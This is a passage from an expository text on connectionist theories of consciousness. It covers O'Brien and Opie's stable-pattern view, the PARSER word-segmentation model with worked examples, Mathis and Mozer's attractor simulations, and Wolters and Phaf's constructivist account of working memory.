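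On that theory, the content of a pattern depends on its place among all the stable patterns the network can produce across its possible inputs. O'Brien and Opie call this range a representational landscape. Researchers can map it by recording a network's patterns for many inputs and finding which ones resemble each other. But O'Brien and Opie describe it as the landscape of a "trained-up" network. NETtalk, for example, can produce a range of patterns from the start, but these patterns mirror the relations between letters and sounds only after training.

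Vinter and Perruchet's objection can be restated without relying on the word "stable". O'Brien and Opie equate experience with stable patterns that represent something, and they hold that what an experience is like consists in the information it carries. If a network's patterns represent nothing before training, then on this view they are not experiences, however stable they are.

They also could not easily say that content is irrelevant to whether there is an experience, because their answer to Gilman's question about the 28 cells in a dish relies on it. They said that their theory of content puts some minimal constraints on both when experiences arise and what they are like.

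Perhaps the best solution is to let content come in degrees. Even an untrained network's patterns can reflect some of the structure of its inputs. Suppose three sounds are each described by their loudness in a low and a high register, with P at (4, 1), Q at (4, 2) and R at (1, 4). P and Q are similar and R is different. Two units receive these numbers through arbitrary weights, 1 and −2 for one unit and 2 and 1 for the other. The unit levels are then (2, 9) for P, (0, 10) for Q and (−7, 6) for R, and each pattern stays constant as long as its sound continues. The patterns for P and Q are about 2.2 apart, while R's is more than 8 from either. The relations among the patterns therefore roughly match those among the sounds, although the network has learned nothing.

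Some choices of weights would not give a good enough match. If all four weights were 1, P and R would both produce (5, 5), so the network would respond identically to the two most dissimilar sounds. But where the match is good enough, O'Brien and Opie could say that an untrained network represents sounds crudely and does not yet represent words. This fairly describes what a listener experiences on first hearing a foreign language.

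The difficulty with this answer is that the three patterns would match three towns as well as they match the sounds, if two of the towns were close together and the third was far away. Something has to make the patterns represent sounds rather than towns. O'Brien and Opie can't say that it is their being caused by sounds, because they want to explain content by structural resemblance instead of by causal relations between the brain and the world. The problem is easy to overlook in NETtalk's case because its designers chose a task and trained it until it succeeded, so everyone knows what its patterns are supposed to match. But the designers' purpose is no more a part of the network than the source of its inputs is, so the trained network has the same problem as the untrained one, where it is just easier to see.

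The landscape theory is also hard to reconcile with the claim that a pattern of activity *is* the experience. With the weights for A alone, the four-unit network has two stable states, A and its mirror image. After it has learned B, it has four. The activity that makes up A is the same in both cases, but its place in the range of possible patterns has changed, so its content may have changed too. If what an experience is like depends on its content, the same pattern could be one experience before learning and a different one afterwards. O'Brien and Opie could include the weights in the physical basis of experience, but they had assigned the weights to the unconscious.

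Lloyd's commentary proposed a more drastic remedy, which was for O'Brien and Opie to describe experience simply as a complex state of the brain and stop equating it with representation. He thought that if states of consciousness are defined by their intrinsic properties, they cannot also carry information about an outside world, at least on most accounts of representation. O'Brien and Opie preferred to change those accounts. Had they taken Lloyd's advice, the problem about training would have disappeared, because a network could have experiences as soon as it first settled, whether or not its patterns matched anything. But any random network of neurons that settled would then have had an experience too, and the theory of content could no longer have helped to exclude any of them.

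Destrebecqz and Cleeremans (2002) offered a middle position in a later response to a longer statement of Perruchet and Vinter's views. They proposed that consciousness is a matter of degree and depends on the quality of a representation. Applied to training, this suggests that experience would grow gradually as a network's representations improve, with no first moment to find. The case of the foreign language complicates the idea, because a listener may hear every sound vividly and still hear no words. One would have to assess quality separately for each kind of content, and say that the listener's representations of sounds are already good while those of words are poor.

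### Four claims about experience and learning

Separating four claims makes much of the disagreement clearer. In the table, "past learning" means any earlier weight change that prepared the network for its present task.

| Claim | Vinter and Perruchet | O'Brien and Opie |
|---|---|---|
| Experience occurs during training | Yes, from the first exposure | Yes, except perhaps in a network with no earlier training |
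| Experience helps to cause learning | Yes | Yes |
| Past learning is necessary for experience | No, as regards the material being learned | Unclear |
| The content of experience depends on past learning | Yes | Yes |

The example of the listener in step 5 supports only the claim that experience occurs during training. The listener could hear the speech while learning from it even if the hearing had no effect on the learning, just as an engine makes noise that does not move the car. The example also does not show what happens in an untrained network, because an adult's auditory networks are already trained. The first sounds that a fetus or newborn hears would be a better test, but it is not obvious what a fetus or newborn experiences.

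Vinter and Perruchet cared most about the claim that experience helps to cause learning, and they later made it the basis of a general theory. In *The self-organizing consciousness* (2002), they propose that simple associative processes work directly on conscious representations, gradually making people's experience match the structure of the world. A shorter version, *La conscience auto-organisatrice*, adds that the only representations people create and manipulate are those that make up their momentary experience. If so, associative learning has no unconscious representations to work on. Perruchet applied the idea to language in *Statistical approaches to language acquisition and the self-organizing consciousness*, arguing that the interaction over time between the properties of conscious experience and those of language is enough to explain how people master a language.

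O'Brien and Opie can accept that experience causes learning without adopting this whole theory. If an experience is a pattern of firing, then the experience has whatever effect the firing has on the synapses. But on their view, a stable pattern that left every weight unchanged would still be an experience, so they need not hold that a subject is learning whenever it has an experience.

They are least clear about whether a subject must have learned something beforehand. Their phrase about trained networks suggests that past learning is necessary. But they also insist that experience is intrinsic to a network's activity, which implies that past learning is not necessary, since a network could have the same weights without the same history. To be consistent, they should drop the requirement of training and ask only for a structure that can represent something. Vinter and Perruchet also need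 a starting structure, because a listener who divides unknown speech into fragments must already be able to hear the sounds that make up the fragments.

Both sides agree that what people experience depends on what they have learned. People who have learned nothing may still have experiences, just as the English speaker still hears the news in French without understanding it. The two sides explain this dependence differently. O'Brien and Opie hold that past learning affects experience through a network's weights, which determine where the network can settle. Vinter and Perruchet describe the influence at the level of the experiences themselves. In PARSER, their computer model of how listeners find words in speech, a fragment that the listener has consciously perceived often enough begins to determine how the listener divides later speech.

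## Conscious chunks that shape later chunks

PARSER is a small program, but in 2002 Perruchet and Vinter made it the main example for their theory of the self-organizing consciousness. On this theory, unconscious processes produce and link representations, but every representation is conscious.

The linking follows the rules of associative learning. Things a person attends to together become associated, and the association grows stronger when they recur together and fades when they do not. Perruchet and Vinter also tie experience to attention more closely than O'Brien and Opie do. They regard attention as a process and conscious content as its result, so people experience only what they attend to.

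Suppose a person hears a tone before each of several electric shocks, later forgets the pairing, and still flinches at the tone. A common explanation is that the person unconsciously remembers the pairing and unconsciously infers that a shock is coming. Perruchet and Vinter suggest instead that the shocks changed the person's experience of the tone, which now sounds unpleasant in itself, and that the person flinches without inferring anything.

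They treat memory in a similar way. A photographic slide in a drawer is only a film with coloured dots, and it shows someone a pencil only when projected onto a screen. In their view, a brain likewise stores only the capacity to produce the experience of a pencil, not a picture of one. They also deny that activity in the retina represents anything, because they require a representation to be able to evoke other representations or take part in reasoning. This spares them the problem that the retina poses for O'Brien and Opie. But it defines representation by what a state does rather than what it is made of, which brings their view closer to a process theory.

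### Finding words in unbroken speech

Ordinary speech has few pauses between words, so a language learner has to work out where words begin and end. Stress and rhythm help, but they cannot fully explain how learners do this. English words, for example, tend to begin with a strong syllable, but to discover this from the words themselves, a learner would already have to know some of them. Perruchet and Vinter (1998), in *PARSER*, therefore set out to explain experiments that had removed such cues.

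In 1996 the psychologist Jenny Saffran and colleagues played adults an artificial language with six words: *babupu*, *bupada*, *dutaba*, *patubi*, *pidabu* and *tutibu*. A speech synthesizer read them in random order for 21 minutes, without pauses or changes of stress. The listeners then heard pairs of items and chose the one that sounded more like a word of the language. They chose correctly on 76 per cent of trials, or 65 per cent when the wrong item contained a permissible pair of syllables.

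These listeners knew they were supposed to look for words. In a 1997 experiment, other adults made pictures with a colouring program while the recording played in the background, and nobody told them that it contained a language. They still chose correctly on 58.6 per cent of trials. A group that coloured and listened for two sessions reached 73.1 per cent. Saffran's team also tested eight-month-old infants, who heard a language of four words for two minutes. The infants listened to non-words for about 850 milliseconds longer than to words, out of about eight seconds in total, presumably because the non-words were new to them.

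Saffran and colleagues explained these results by transition probabilities. The transition probability from one syllable to another is the proportion of times that the second follows the first. In the six-word language, *ta* always follows *du*, so the probability is 1. Several different syllables can follow the last syllable of a word, so probabilities tend to be lower there. A listener who tracked them could place a word boundary at each dip. Saffran's team admitted that this would take a lot of calculation. Perruchet and Vinter thought that people could find the words without calculating probabilities.

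### From syllables to words

Adults who read a meaningless string of consonants group a few letters together rather than reading letter by letter. Perruchet and Vinter assume that people listen to an unknown language in the same way. They attend to a few syllables at a time, and each group becomes a chunk. Most of the first chunks are wrong, but a chunk that matches a word, or part of one, is more likely to recur than one that straddles two words, so forgetting mostly removes the wrong ones.

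PARSER keeps a list of units, each with a weight that stands for how familiar it is. (These weights belong to whole units and are not connection weights.) At the start the list contains only single syllables, with a weight of 1 each. The program then works through the speech one percept at a time, a percept being what the simulated listener takes in at once:

1. The program draws a random number from 1 to 3, which sets how many units the next percept will contain.
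2. It fills the percept with the next stretch of speech. At each point it uses the longest unit on the list that fits and has a weight of at least 1, the threshold for guiding perception.
3. If the percept is new, the program adds it to the list with a weight of 1. If the percept is already there, its weight rises by 0.5. Any smaller units that make up the percept also gain 0.5.
4. Every unit that was already on the list loses 0.05, which simulates forgetting.
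5. A unit that shares a syllable with the percept, but is not part of it, loses another 0.005. This simulates interference between similar memories.
6. A unit whose weight falls to zero drops off the list, although the original syllables always remain available.

A new unit can therefore guide only the next percept, after which its weight is 0.95. If it does not recur, it disappears after 20 percepts.

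An invented language with only three words can show the process. Its words are *tibu*, *dako* and *pemi*. Suppose the speech begins *tibudakopemitibudakotibupemitibudako*. The table tracks the word *tibu* and the sequence *buda*, which spans the boundary between *tibu* and *dako*. It leaves out interference, which is ten times weaker than forgetting. The numbers in the second column are one possible result of the random draws.

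| Percept | Units drawn | Content | Weight of *tibu* | Weight of *buda* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ti | – | – |
| 2 | 2 | bu + da | – | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | ko | – | 0.95 |
| 4 | 2 | pe + mi | – | 0.90 |
| 5 | 2 | ti + bu | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 2 | da + ko | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 2 | ti + bu | 1.40 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 2 | pe + mi | 1.35 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 1 | tibu | 1.80 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 2 | da + ko | 1.75 | 0.60 |

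At the seventh percept, the weight of *tibu* is just below the threshold, so the simulated listener still perceives *ti* and *bu* as two units. But the pair matches *tibu*, which is already on the list, so the weight of *tibu* rises to 1.40 and it can guide perception from then on.

The effect appears at the ninth percept, when the speech (*tibudako*) and the draws (1 and 2) are the same as at the start. The first time, these draws produced *ti* and *buda*. Now the single unit is *tibu*, and the next percept begins at *da*. While *tibu* stays above the threshold, *bu* cannot separate from it to join *da*, so *buda* cannot recur. The weight of *buda* falls by 0.05 with each percept and reaches zero at the twenty-second. If *tibu* appears in every third percept until then, its weight will have risen to 3.15.

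Nothing in PARSER settles into a stable state. Each percept is complete as soon as the program fills it, and only the weights on the list change gradually. O'Brien and Opie could suppose that each percept corresponds to a stable state in one of the listener's networks, but PARSER provides no evidence for this.

### How the simulations compare with people

Perruchet and Vinter ran the program 100 times on the six-word language. On average, the six words became the six strongest units on the list after 2,064 syllables, and every wrong unit had disappeared after 3,837, leaving only words and strings of whole words. Saffran's adults had heard 4,536 syllables. After that many syllables, all 100 runs had reached the first stage and 72 had reached the second.

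The program needed little memory. Apart from single syllables, it never had more than nine units that could guide perception at the same time. It also worked on a language whose words ranged from one to five syllables. Three-syllable words alone might have given it an unfair advantage, because it takes in up to three units at a time.

The program learned the language better than people do. Perruchet and Vinter suggest that adding noise would reduce its performance to the human level. This is plausible, but it means the first simulation shows only that the method is powerful enough to learn the language, not that people use it.

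The colouring experiment posed a different problem for the theory, which requires attention, because the participants were busy with something else. Perruchet and Vinter point out that nobody had told them to ignore the recording. They also calculate that knowing a single word would be enough to score about as well as the adults, who averaged 21.1 out of 36. Each of the six words appeared in six of the test's 36 pairs. Somebody who knew one word would get those six pairs right and half of the other 30 by guessing, for a total of 21, or 58.3 per cent. When PARSER processed only 3 per cent of the recording, in short bursts, it scored 21.3. This shows that a few moments of attention could have been enough, but it is weaker evidence that they produced the adults' score, because Perruchet and Vinter chose the percentage to fit the result.

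They also had to adjust the program for the infants' language. With only four words, the same word sequences recur so often that the program began to treat them as units. Raising the forgetting rate from 0.05 to 0.08 solved this. After 540 syllables, the amount the infants had heard, the program had found at least one of the two test words in 93 of 100 runs and had not stored a test item that straddled a word boundary in any of them. Infants may well forget faster than adults, but Perruchet and Vinter admit that this was not why they made the change.

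PARSER did not fully reproduce one of Saffran's results. Saffran's adults did better on the three words with the highest transition probabilities (79 per cent correct) than on the other three (72 per cent). PARSER learned one of the easier words, *dutaba*, best, but had the most trouble with the other two, *pidabu* and *tutibu*. Both end in *bu*, the most frequent syllable in the language. Perruchet and Vinter speculate that people notice a syllable they hear so often and use it as a marker, which PARSER cannot do.

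Natural speech would be much harder for PARSER. One collection of speech to babies under 16 weeks old contains 1,888 different words, and Perruchet and Vinter suspect that most units would disappear from its list before they came up again. They propose a forgetting curve that falls steeply at first and then levels off, which is closer to how human memory works. Martin Redington, a psychologist who commented on their 2002 article, had explored several chunking models and expected PARSER to do worse on natural speech than an existing model.

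### Chunks or probabilities

That rival was a model by Michael Brent and Timothy Cartwright, which in effect compares the possible ways of dividing an utterance and favours those with few new words, short new words and frequent words. In a review, Brent (1999) found that every proposed model relied on either the beginnings and ends of utterances, the predictability of each sound, or words it already recognised. Elman's network relies on predictability, while PARSER uses the units it has already found to divide the rest of the speech.

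The different kinds of model find the same words in most artificial languages, so distinguishing the models takes specially designed experiments. Ansgar Endress and Jacques Mehler used what they called phantom words. Suppose a language has the words *tibuko*, *pebuda* and *timida*. *Bu* follows *ti* half the time, and *ko* and *da* each follow *bu* half the time. The phantom word *tibuda* therefore has the same transition probabilities as the real word *tibuko*, although listeners never hear it. A listener who knew only the probabilities could not tell the two apart, whereas PARSER can store only sequences that have occurred.

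Endress and Mehler found that listeners did not prefer words to phantom words, which suggested that people track probabilities without forming word-like units. *Beyond transitional probability computations* (2012) objects that the listeners may have found the synthetic speech hard to understand. In three experiments under similar conditions, people extracted the words after only five minutes. This result removes a serious difficulty for PARSER, though listeners who remember words may also track probabilities.

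Another design uses backward probabilities. A forward probability is the chance that *ti* is followed by *bu*, and a backward probability is the chance that *bu* is preceded by *ti*. The two can differ greatly. In English, *u* nearly always follows *q*, but many other letters can come before *u*. Perruchet and Stéphane Desaulty reported in 2008 that adults found words as well when only backward probabilities were informative as when only forward ones were. This result is hard to explain with a model that only predicts what comes next. PARSER has no built-in direction, because interference weakens the unit *tibu* both when *ti* occurs without *bu* and when *bu* occurs without *ti*, although the effect is small, at 0.005 each time.

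Robert French, Caspar Addyman and Denis Mareschal reproduced such results with a connectionist network, which they described in *TRACX* (2011). The network receives two items side by side and learns to reproduce them as its output. Its hidden layer is only half as wide as the input, so it must compress the pair. If the output is close enough to the input, the pair counts as recognised, and the compressed pattern takes the place of the first item while the next syllable takes the place of the second. After enough exposure to *tibu*, for instance, the network would treat it as one item and pair it with *da*. If the output is too inaccurate, the second syllable moves into first place and the network starts again.

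Like PARSER, TRACX builds chunks out of chunks, but it stores them in connection weights instead of a list. French and colleagues reported that it matched human results better than PARSER or a network like Elman's, and that eight-month-old infants can also use backward probabilities. So the success of chunking does not depend on PARSER's particular rules. They called their mechanism *implicit* chunk recognition, which suggests they saw no need for the chunks to be conscious.

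*New evidence for chunk-based models in word segmentation* most directly tests whether old chunks shape new ones, by examining how learning one artificial language affects the learning of a second. In PARSER, if a listener has learned *buda* as a word and then hears a language containing *tibu* and *dako*, *buda* still guides perception. The listener would divide *tibudako* into *ti*, *buda* and *ko*, and each repetition would strengthen the wrong chunk. Simulations with PARSER predicted that such listeners would at first score below chance on the new language, while a model based on transition probabilities predicted that they would score above chance. The listeners scored below chance, which supports the central claim that what people have learned to hear as a unit changes how they divide what they hear next.

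PARSER also did well when listeners had several kinds of information at once. *Exploiting multiple sources of information in learning an artificial language* compares PARSER with models based on transition probabilities and with models, like Brent and Cartwright's, that look for the most economical description. It argues that PARSER can account for the whole pattern of results without special adjustments. Perruchet co-wrote this study and the two that tested phantom words and first languages, so more tests by other groups would be valuable.

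Recent work from other groups is less favourable to PARSER. *When forgetting fosters learning* (2021), by Endress and Scott Johnson, describes a network that stores no chunks. Its units excite each other more strongly after being active together, and their activity decays at a moderate rate. The network is sensitive to forward and backward probabilities and responds to phantom words much as people sometimes do. Forgetting is as important here as in PARSER, but it acts on individual syllables, not on candidate words. A 2023 study by Lucas Benjamin and colleagues found that tracking transition probabilities was not enough to find four-syllable words unless tiny pauses separated them. This is a problem both for simple probability models and for PARSER, which had found words of four and five syllables without pauses. Perruchet and Vinter had already suggested including pauses by not letting a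 percept extend across one. People may therefore both form chunks and track probabilities, and the experiments have not yet shown how much each contributes.

### What the word "conscious" adds

Perruchet and Vinter accept that PARSER would run exactly the same way if its percepts were unconscious. In their 2002 article, they claim that conscious representations and simple associations are enough to explain learning that other psychologists attribute to sophisticated unconscious calculation. They do not claim that learning requires consciousness. They consider their explanation simpler because everyone knows from their own case that conscious representations exist, while unconscious ones are a theoretical assumption.

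To support it, they argue that the program's percepts match what a listener experiences. The listener first hears short, arbitrary groups of syllables and eventually hears words. Elman's network has no comparable percepts, because its words exist only as a pattern in its errors. Brent and Cartwright's model compares more alternatives than anyone could consciously consider.

Some evidence on the match comes from *The formation of structurally relevant units in artificial grammar learning*, in which people divided strings of letters into groups before and after they became familiar with the material. Their groups did not get larger, but they used fewer different ones, and PARSER reproduced this pattern. The way people divide strings is closer to their experience than a choice between two words is. But the experiment cannot show that the experienced groups caused the learning, because an unconscious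 process that worked out the groups and then made them available to consciousness would have led people to divide the strings in the same way.

Perruchet and Vinter also argue that PARSER works within the limits of conscious thought and even benefits from them. If listeners could take in the whole stream at once, they would have no small groups to select from, and if they never forgot, the wrong groups would accumulate. This is an attractive explanation of why a limited memory can be useful, but it does not show that the process is conscious, because an unconscious process can also be limited. TRACX, for example, handles only two items at a time, and the network that Endress and Johnson describe forgets.

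Takashi Yamauchi, a psychologist, doubted that attention would behave as the theory requires. People tend to lose interest in what they hear repeatedly, so a chunk should attract less attention when it needs more repetition to grow stronger. Saffran's infants, for example, listened longer to the non-words. PARSER avoids the problem by giving every percept the same effect, however familiar. A defender could reply that people who pay little attention to a familiar word still hear it, but this reply separates attention from experience, which the theory treats as two aspects of one phenomenon.

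#### Units below the threshold

Destrebecqz and Cleeremans found a more specific problem, which the worked example illustrates. At the sixth percept, *tibu* has a weight of 0.95, which is too low to guide perception, and the listener is not experiencing it. Yet because *tibu* is still on the list, the next *ti* and *bu* raise its weight to 1.40, rather than the 1.00 they would have given it had it been absent. PARSER therefore contains what looks very much like an unconscious representation that affects later experience. Destrebecqz and Cleeremans proposed replacing the threshold with a gradual scale, on which even weak units have some chance of guiding perception.

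French, who later helped to design TRACX, made a similar point with a thought experiment. Two people have identical brains, and one learns a concept. The memory then decays until stimulating the neurons involved no longer brings the concept to mind. If both people then study the concept, the one who learned it before should learn it faster. French concluded that something unconscious remained and affected later learning.

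Perruchet and Vinter had anticipated this objection in an appendix. They admit that the list seems to contradict their theory, but say that it is only a programming convenience. A more realistic model would keep no list, and each percept would instead strengthen a path through the brain, so that the same sounds would produce the same percept more easily next time. In French's example, only a stronger path would remain, and a path represents nothing until it is used.

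This answer is consistent, but it brings their theory closer to O'Brien and Opie's. O'Brien and Opie recommended such a change in their commentary, advising Perruchet and Vinter to deny only that *activation patterns* can represent something unconsciously, and to let connection weights carry unconscious information. Perruchet and Vinter agreed that a neural network would suit their theory better than a list, though they noted that most networks cannot easily use what they have stored as building blocks for new units. If connection weights store the information in both theories, whether the weights "represent" anything is largely a question of wording. O'Brien and Opie's wording has the advantage of making clear how much of learning happens outside experience.

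#### Whether the claim could be false

Dienes and Perner worried that "all representations are conscious" might be true by definition. Perruchet and Vinter say that a representation can evoke other representations or take part in deliberate thought. But almost any brain activity leads to further activity, so the first condition excludes little. The second seems to exclude anything unconscious from the start, because people know which of their thoughts are deliberate by being conscious of them. Whenever an experimenter found an unconscious influence, a defender of the claim could call it a process rather than a representation.

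Dienes and Perner suggested a definition that would make the claim testable. A state would count as a representation, in the sense the theory requires, only if it marks its content as fact or as something else, such as pretence. For example, a child who pretends that a banana is a telephone has two descriptions of the same object and treats only one of them as fact. Whether all such states are conscious would then be an open question, and Dienes and Perner thought that hypnosis might provide exceptions.

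PARSER can be tested even more simply. The theory implies that a chunk guides perception only if the listener has already experienced it as a unit. This claim would be false if a chunk changed how people divided speech before they had ever heard it as a unit. Researchers would have to ask people about their experience during learning and not only afterwards, since people may forget how they first heard the sounds. Experiments on learning without awareness face the same difficulty in general.

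#### Whether experience does the work

Even if every useful chunk were conscious, consciousness might play no part in the learning. Martin Kurthen of the University of Bonn accepted that associations could replace unconscious inferences, but saw no reason why the associations had to link experiences. They might instead link patterns of brain activity that happen to accompany experiences. In their response, Perruchet and Vinter refused to set consciousness aside, arguing that it was implausible for people to have a powerful unconscious calculator while their conscious thinking has to manage with far more limited means. This is a fair argument against such a calculator, but it doesn't answer Kurthen, who didn't believe in one either.

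Velmans, who had also criticised O'Brien and Opie, argued more generally that being conscious of a mental process does not mean that consciousness carries it out, just as watching a kettle does not make it boil. If every physical event in the brain has a sufficient physical cause, the experience of hearing a chunk is not needed to strengthen it.

Perruchet and Vinter say that their theory concerns the contents of consciousness and does not try to explain how the brain produces it. They could borrow O'Brien and Opie's answer that an experience is identical to a pattern of activity, so it is not a second cause whose role needs explaining. The word "conscious" would then describe what kind of thing a chunk is, although it would not change how PARSER runs. But the word-learning experiments do not test whether experiences are patterns of activity.

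## Settled states as material for working memory

PARSER works without settling, so it cannot show how a stable state might be useful. In *On the Computational Utility of Consciousness*, from the mid-1990s, the University of Colorado computer scientists Mathis and Mozer described networks in which each stage of a task ends in a stable state and the next stage starts from it. They asked how a person's information processing differs when the person is conscious of something and when the same information is unconscious. They said they were not trying to explain subjective experience, and they were unsure whether science could investigate it.

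### A fast guess and a slower clean-up

Mathis and Mozer assume that the mind consists of specialised modules, such as one for recognising objects and another for recognising written words. In each module, a feed-forward mapping turns the input into a rough output almost at once. A slower relaxation then moves this output to a nearby "well-formed" state, one that other modules can interpret. For a module that deals with digits, 3 and 8 are well-formed states, but a mixture of the two is not.

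Relaxation removes small errors from the mapping's output, but when an error is large enough to favor the wrong answer, relaxation makes that answer definite. Suppose the mapping leaves the unit for 8 at 0.7 and the unit for 3 at 0.3. Relaxation will raise the 8 to 1 and lower the 3 to 0, even if the correct answer was 3.

On Mathis and Mozer's theory, a module's output enters consciousness if it persists for long enough. It will persist if it is an attractor and the module's input stays roughly constant. As in O'Brien and Opie's vehicle theory, no central module is involved, and the output of any module can become conscious. Mathis and Mozer did not say how long the output must persist. They also admitted that nobody could test the theory rigorously until someone had specified what the modules are.

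### Addition, choice and influence

Their first simulation added pairs of two-digit numbers in three steps. For 48 + 62, the first step writes 0 and carries 1, the second writes 1 and carries 1, and the third writes the final 1 to give 110. The network had a group of units for each digit of the problem, the answer and the carries, with one unit for each possible value. A state was well-formed if no group had more than one active unit. A group with no active unit stood for a digit still unknown. At every step, the partial answer returned to the input along with the original problem.

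Mathis and Mozer trained the mapping on the individual steps and wired the relaxation by hand. They ran the network for 200 updates on problems outside its training set, with and without relaxation. Relaxation increased the share of correct answers at every training set size. The mapping could in principle have learned to work without relaxation, but it made small errors. Without relaxation, an error in the first step became part of the input to the second, so the sequence drifted away from the correct steps. With relaxation, each step began from clean digits. Each partial answer also stayed steady for a while before the next one replaced it, and Mathis and Mozer compared this sequence to the series of conscious states in a person doing the sum.

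The second simulation dealt with choices. A module learned two sequences of states, ABCD and AEFG, and then started at A, which both share. B and E each became partly active. With relaxation, the module settled into B and completed ABCD. Without it, the two sequences blended and the activity degenerated. Nothing made B the better choice, although in everyday life the context would usually favour one option.

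In the third simulation, one module sent its output to another. Each had ten attractors, and the receiving module had learned to match each of the sender's states with one of its own. The receiver began in its first state while Mathis and Mozer held the sender in a fixed state of their choosing:

| State of the sender | How long it lasted | Did the receiver change to match? |
|---|---|---|
| Second attractor | 50 time steps | Yes |
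| Second attractor | 30 time steps | No |
| Mixture of second and third | Persistent | No |

A state therefore had to be both persistent and well-formed to bring the next module into a matching state. The mixture in the last row raises a difficulty for O'Brien and Opie. It was constant, so by their definition it would count as stable and hence as an experience, although it was not an attractor and could not bring the next module into a matching state. They could require the network to have settled into the pattern by itself, but then stability would depend partly on how a pattern arose.

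These simulations show that settling is useful. To conclude from them that consciousness is useful, one must already accept that persistent states are the conscious ones.

### Seen and masked words

A second paper, Mathis and Mozer's *Conscious and Unconscious Perception* (1996), came closer to evidence about people. Mathis and Mozer claimed that being an attractor is a *necessary* condition for awareness, and they gave stability a numerical measure. At each step the model measures how little a module's state has changed, and it averages these values with more weight on recent steps. The state counts as stable once the average passes a threshold. This is more exact than anything in O'Brien and Opie's article, though the modeller still chooses the threshold. Mathis and Mozer also excluded the rest state, to which a module returns when it has no input. This avoids Gilman's worry about idle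 networks, but only by stipulation.

Their main example was an experiment that the psychologist Anthony Marcel published in 1980. People saw three words in a row and had to decide whether the last was a real word. The second word was ambiguous, such as *bank* after *river* and before either *stream* or *money*. It appeared either for 500 milliseconds or for about 10, followed by a mask, a pattern that kept people from consciously seeing the word. The table gives people's response times and the number of cycles the model took to settle on the last word.

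| Last word | People, *bank* seen | People, *bank* masked | Model, seen | Model, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the meaning suggested by the first word | 499 ms | 511 ms | 44.6 | 46.0 |
| Fits the other meaning | 547 ms | 520 ms | 47.9 | 46.8 |
| Unrelated | 541 ms | 548 ms | 48.0 | 47.9 |

When people saw the ambiguous word, it sped up their response only to the meaning that suited the context, but the word sped up their response to both meanings when the mask hid it.

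In the model, 20 attractors stood for meanings, and activity near an attractor made that attractor easier to reach later. After a long presentation of an ambiguous word, the network settled into one meaning and strengthened mainly that one. In the masked condition, the input stopped after five cycles, and the network passed near both meanings, strengthened both, and fell back to rest. Awareness goes with the selection of a single meaning because, in the model, the state cannot become stable until one meaning has been selected. The masked condition also supports Cleeremans and Jiménez's point against O'Brien and Opie that activity can affect later processing before it has settled.

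Mathis and Mozer found a similar split in an experiment on detection. A square of light flashes briefly, followed by two flanking squares. If the delay is about 75 milliseconds, people report only the flankers. But people asked to respond as soon as they detect anything take about 160 milliseconds at every delay, as if the first square had registered. The model's response times were also nearly constant, at 54, 51 and 51 cycles for short, medium and long delays. In the model, any activity was enough to trigger detection, but a percept required a settled state. Mathis and Mozer predicted that the split would weaken or disappear if people had to tell a square from a circle, because telling them apart takes more than a burst of activity.

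The modellers in both papers built the attractors in by hand. St. Clair and Noelle (2010), in *A Biologically Plausible Account of the Computational Utility of Consciousness*, reproduced the attractor dynamics that Marcel's result requires in Leabra, a framework for modelling the cortex under biological constraints. In their model, the attractors arose from the balance between excitatory and inhibitory connections. This makes it more credible that the cortex has suitable attractors, but it adds no evidence about whether attractors are linked to experience.

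Mozer himself later had other doubts about the older model. In *Theories of Access Consciousness*, Colagrosso and Mozer noted that it dealt with priming data less reliable than those now available, and that nobody knew how much its behaviour depended on arbitrary assumptions. Their replacement keeps the idea that a representation must be definite and must last long enough to reach other systems. But it is a theory of access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, action and speech, and like the original it does not address phenomenal experience.

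### Ingredients and constructions

The addition network sends each settled answer back to its own input. In *Constructing consciousness*, Wolters and Phaf (1999) think that experience arises in a far more flexible version of this loop. Following the psychologist George Mandler, they treat settled states as material for a later construction, which they believe produces the experience. People need this construction to appraise a situation, imagine how an action will turn out, make plans and solve problems.

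Wolters and Phaf complained that O'Brien and Opie's networks only react to input. A loud bang could draw attention in such a network, but nothing in it corresponds to someone deliberately looking for her keys. A system that can construct must, in their view, meet four requirements:

1. It can work on every representation that relaxation produces.
2. What it constructs can guide later relaxation, so that attention can shift.
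3. Its constructions have a symbolic form, such as words.
4. Its constructions can make contact with almost anything in memory, so that a person can temporarily combine things that long-term memory does not directly link.

They conclude that construction happens in a kind of working memory, the system that holds and manipulates information over short periods. Two years earlier, in *A Constructivist and Connectionist View on Conscious and Nonconscious Processes*, Phaf and Wolters (1997) had proposed an architecture for it in which a central network serves as long-term memory and loops return the network's output to its input. These loops originally ran through the outside world, as when a person says a word and hears it, or pushes a cup and sees where it ends up. Phaf and Wolters suppose that the loops later became internal, so that people could continue them without the sound or the cup.

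They distinguish three working memories of this sort. One works with silent speech, one with visual and spatial images, and one with bodily sensations. None of them is a central executive or a single global workspace of the kind Baars proposed.

Suppose someone hears "seven, doubled, minus four". The central network settles into the pattern for *seven* and produces the silent word "seven", which returns as input, almost as if the person had heard it again, and keeps the pattern active. When "doubled" arrives, the network combines it with the returning "seven" and settles into *fourteen*. The silent "fourteen" then returns and combines with "minus four" to give *ten*. The person could also picture a blue banana by keeping a colour and a shape active together, even if long-term memory had never linked them.

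None of this requires a change in connection weights. The person already knows how to double and subtract, and the loop only keeps the intermediate results active long enough to use them. The addition network also worked through new problems with fixed weights. Construction in working memory differs from the constructive role in learning that Vinter and Perruchet had in mind, in which an experience changes how a person perceives later material. A construction may leave a memory, and a real brain might use short-lived synaptic changes to hold a construction together. But a person who forgets the whole sum a minute later has still done it and, on Wolters and Phaf's view, experienced doing it.

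### Whether every experience is a construction

Wolters and Phaf explain well what people can do with conscious thoughts, but they are less convincing on why experience should require construction. Someone who gazes at a clear sky experiences blue but does not seem to be assembling or manipulating anything. Wolters and Phaf could reply that keeping the blue active in the visual loop already counts as construction. But construction then becomes hard to distinguish from a stable state in a recurrent network, which they wanted to go beyond.

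The third requirement makes this problem worse, because the throb of a bad tooth does not seem to be a symbol, as the words of a sentence said silently to oneself are. Phaf and Wolters nevertheless provide a working memory for bodily sensations.

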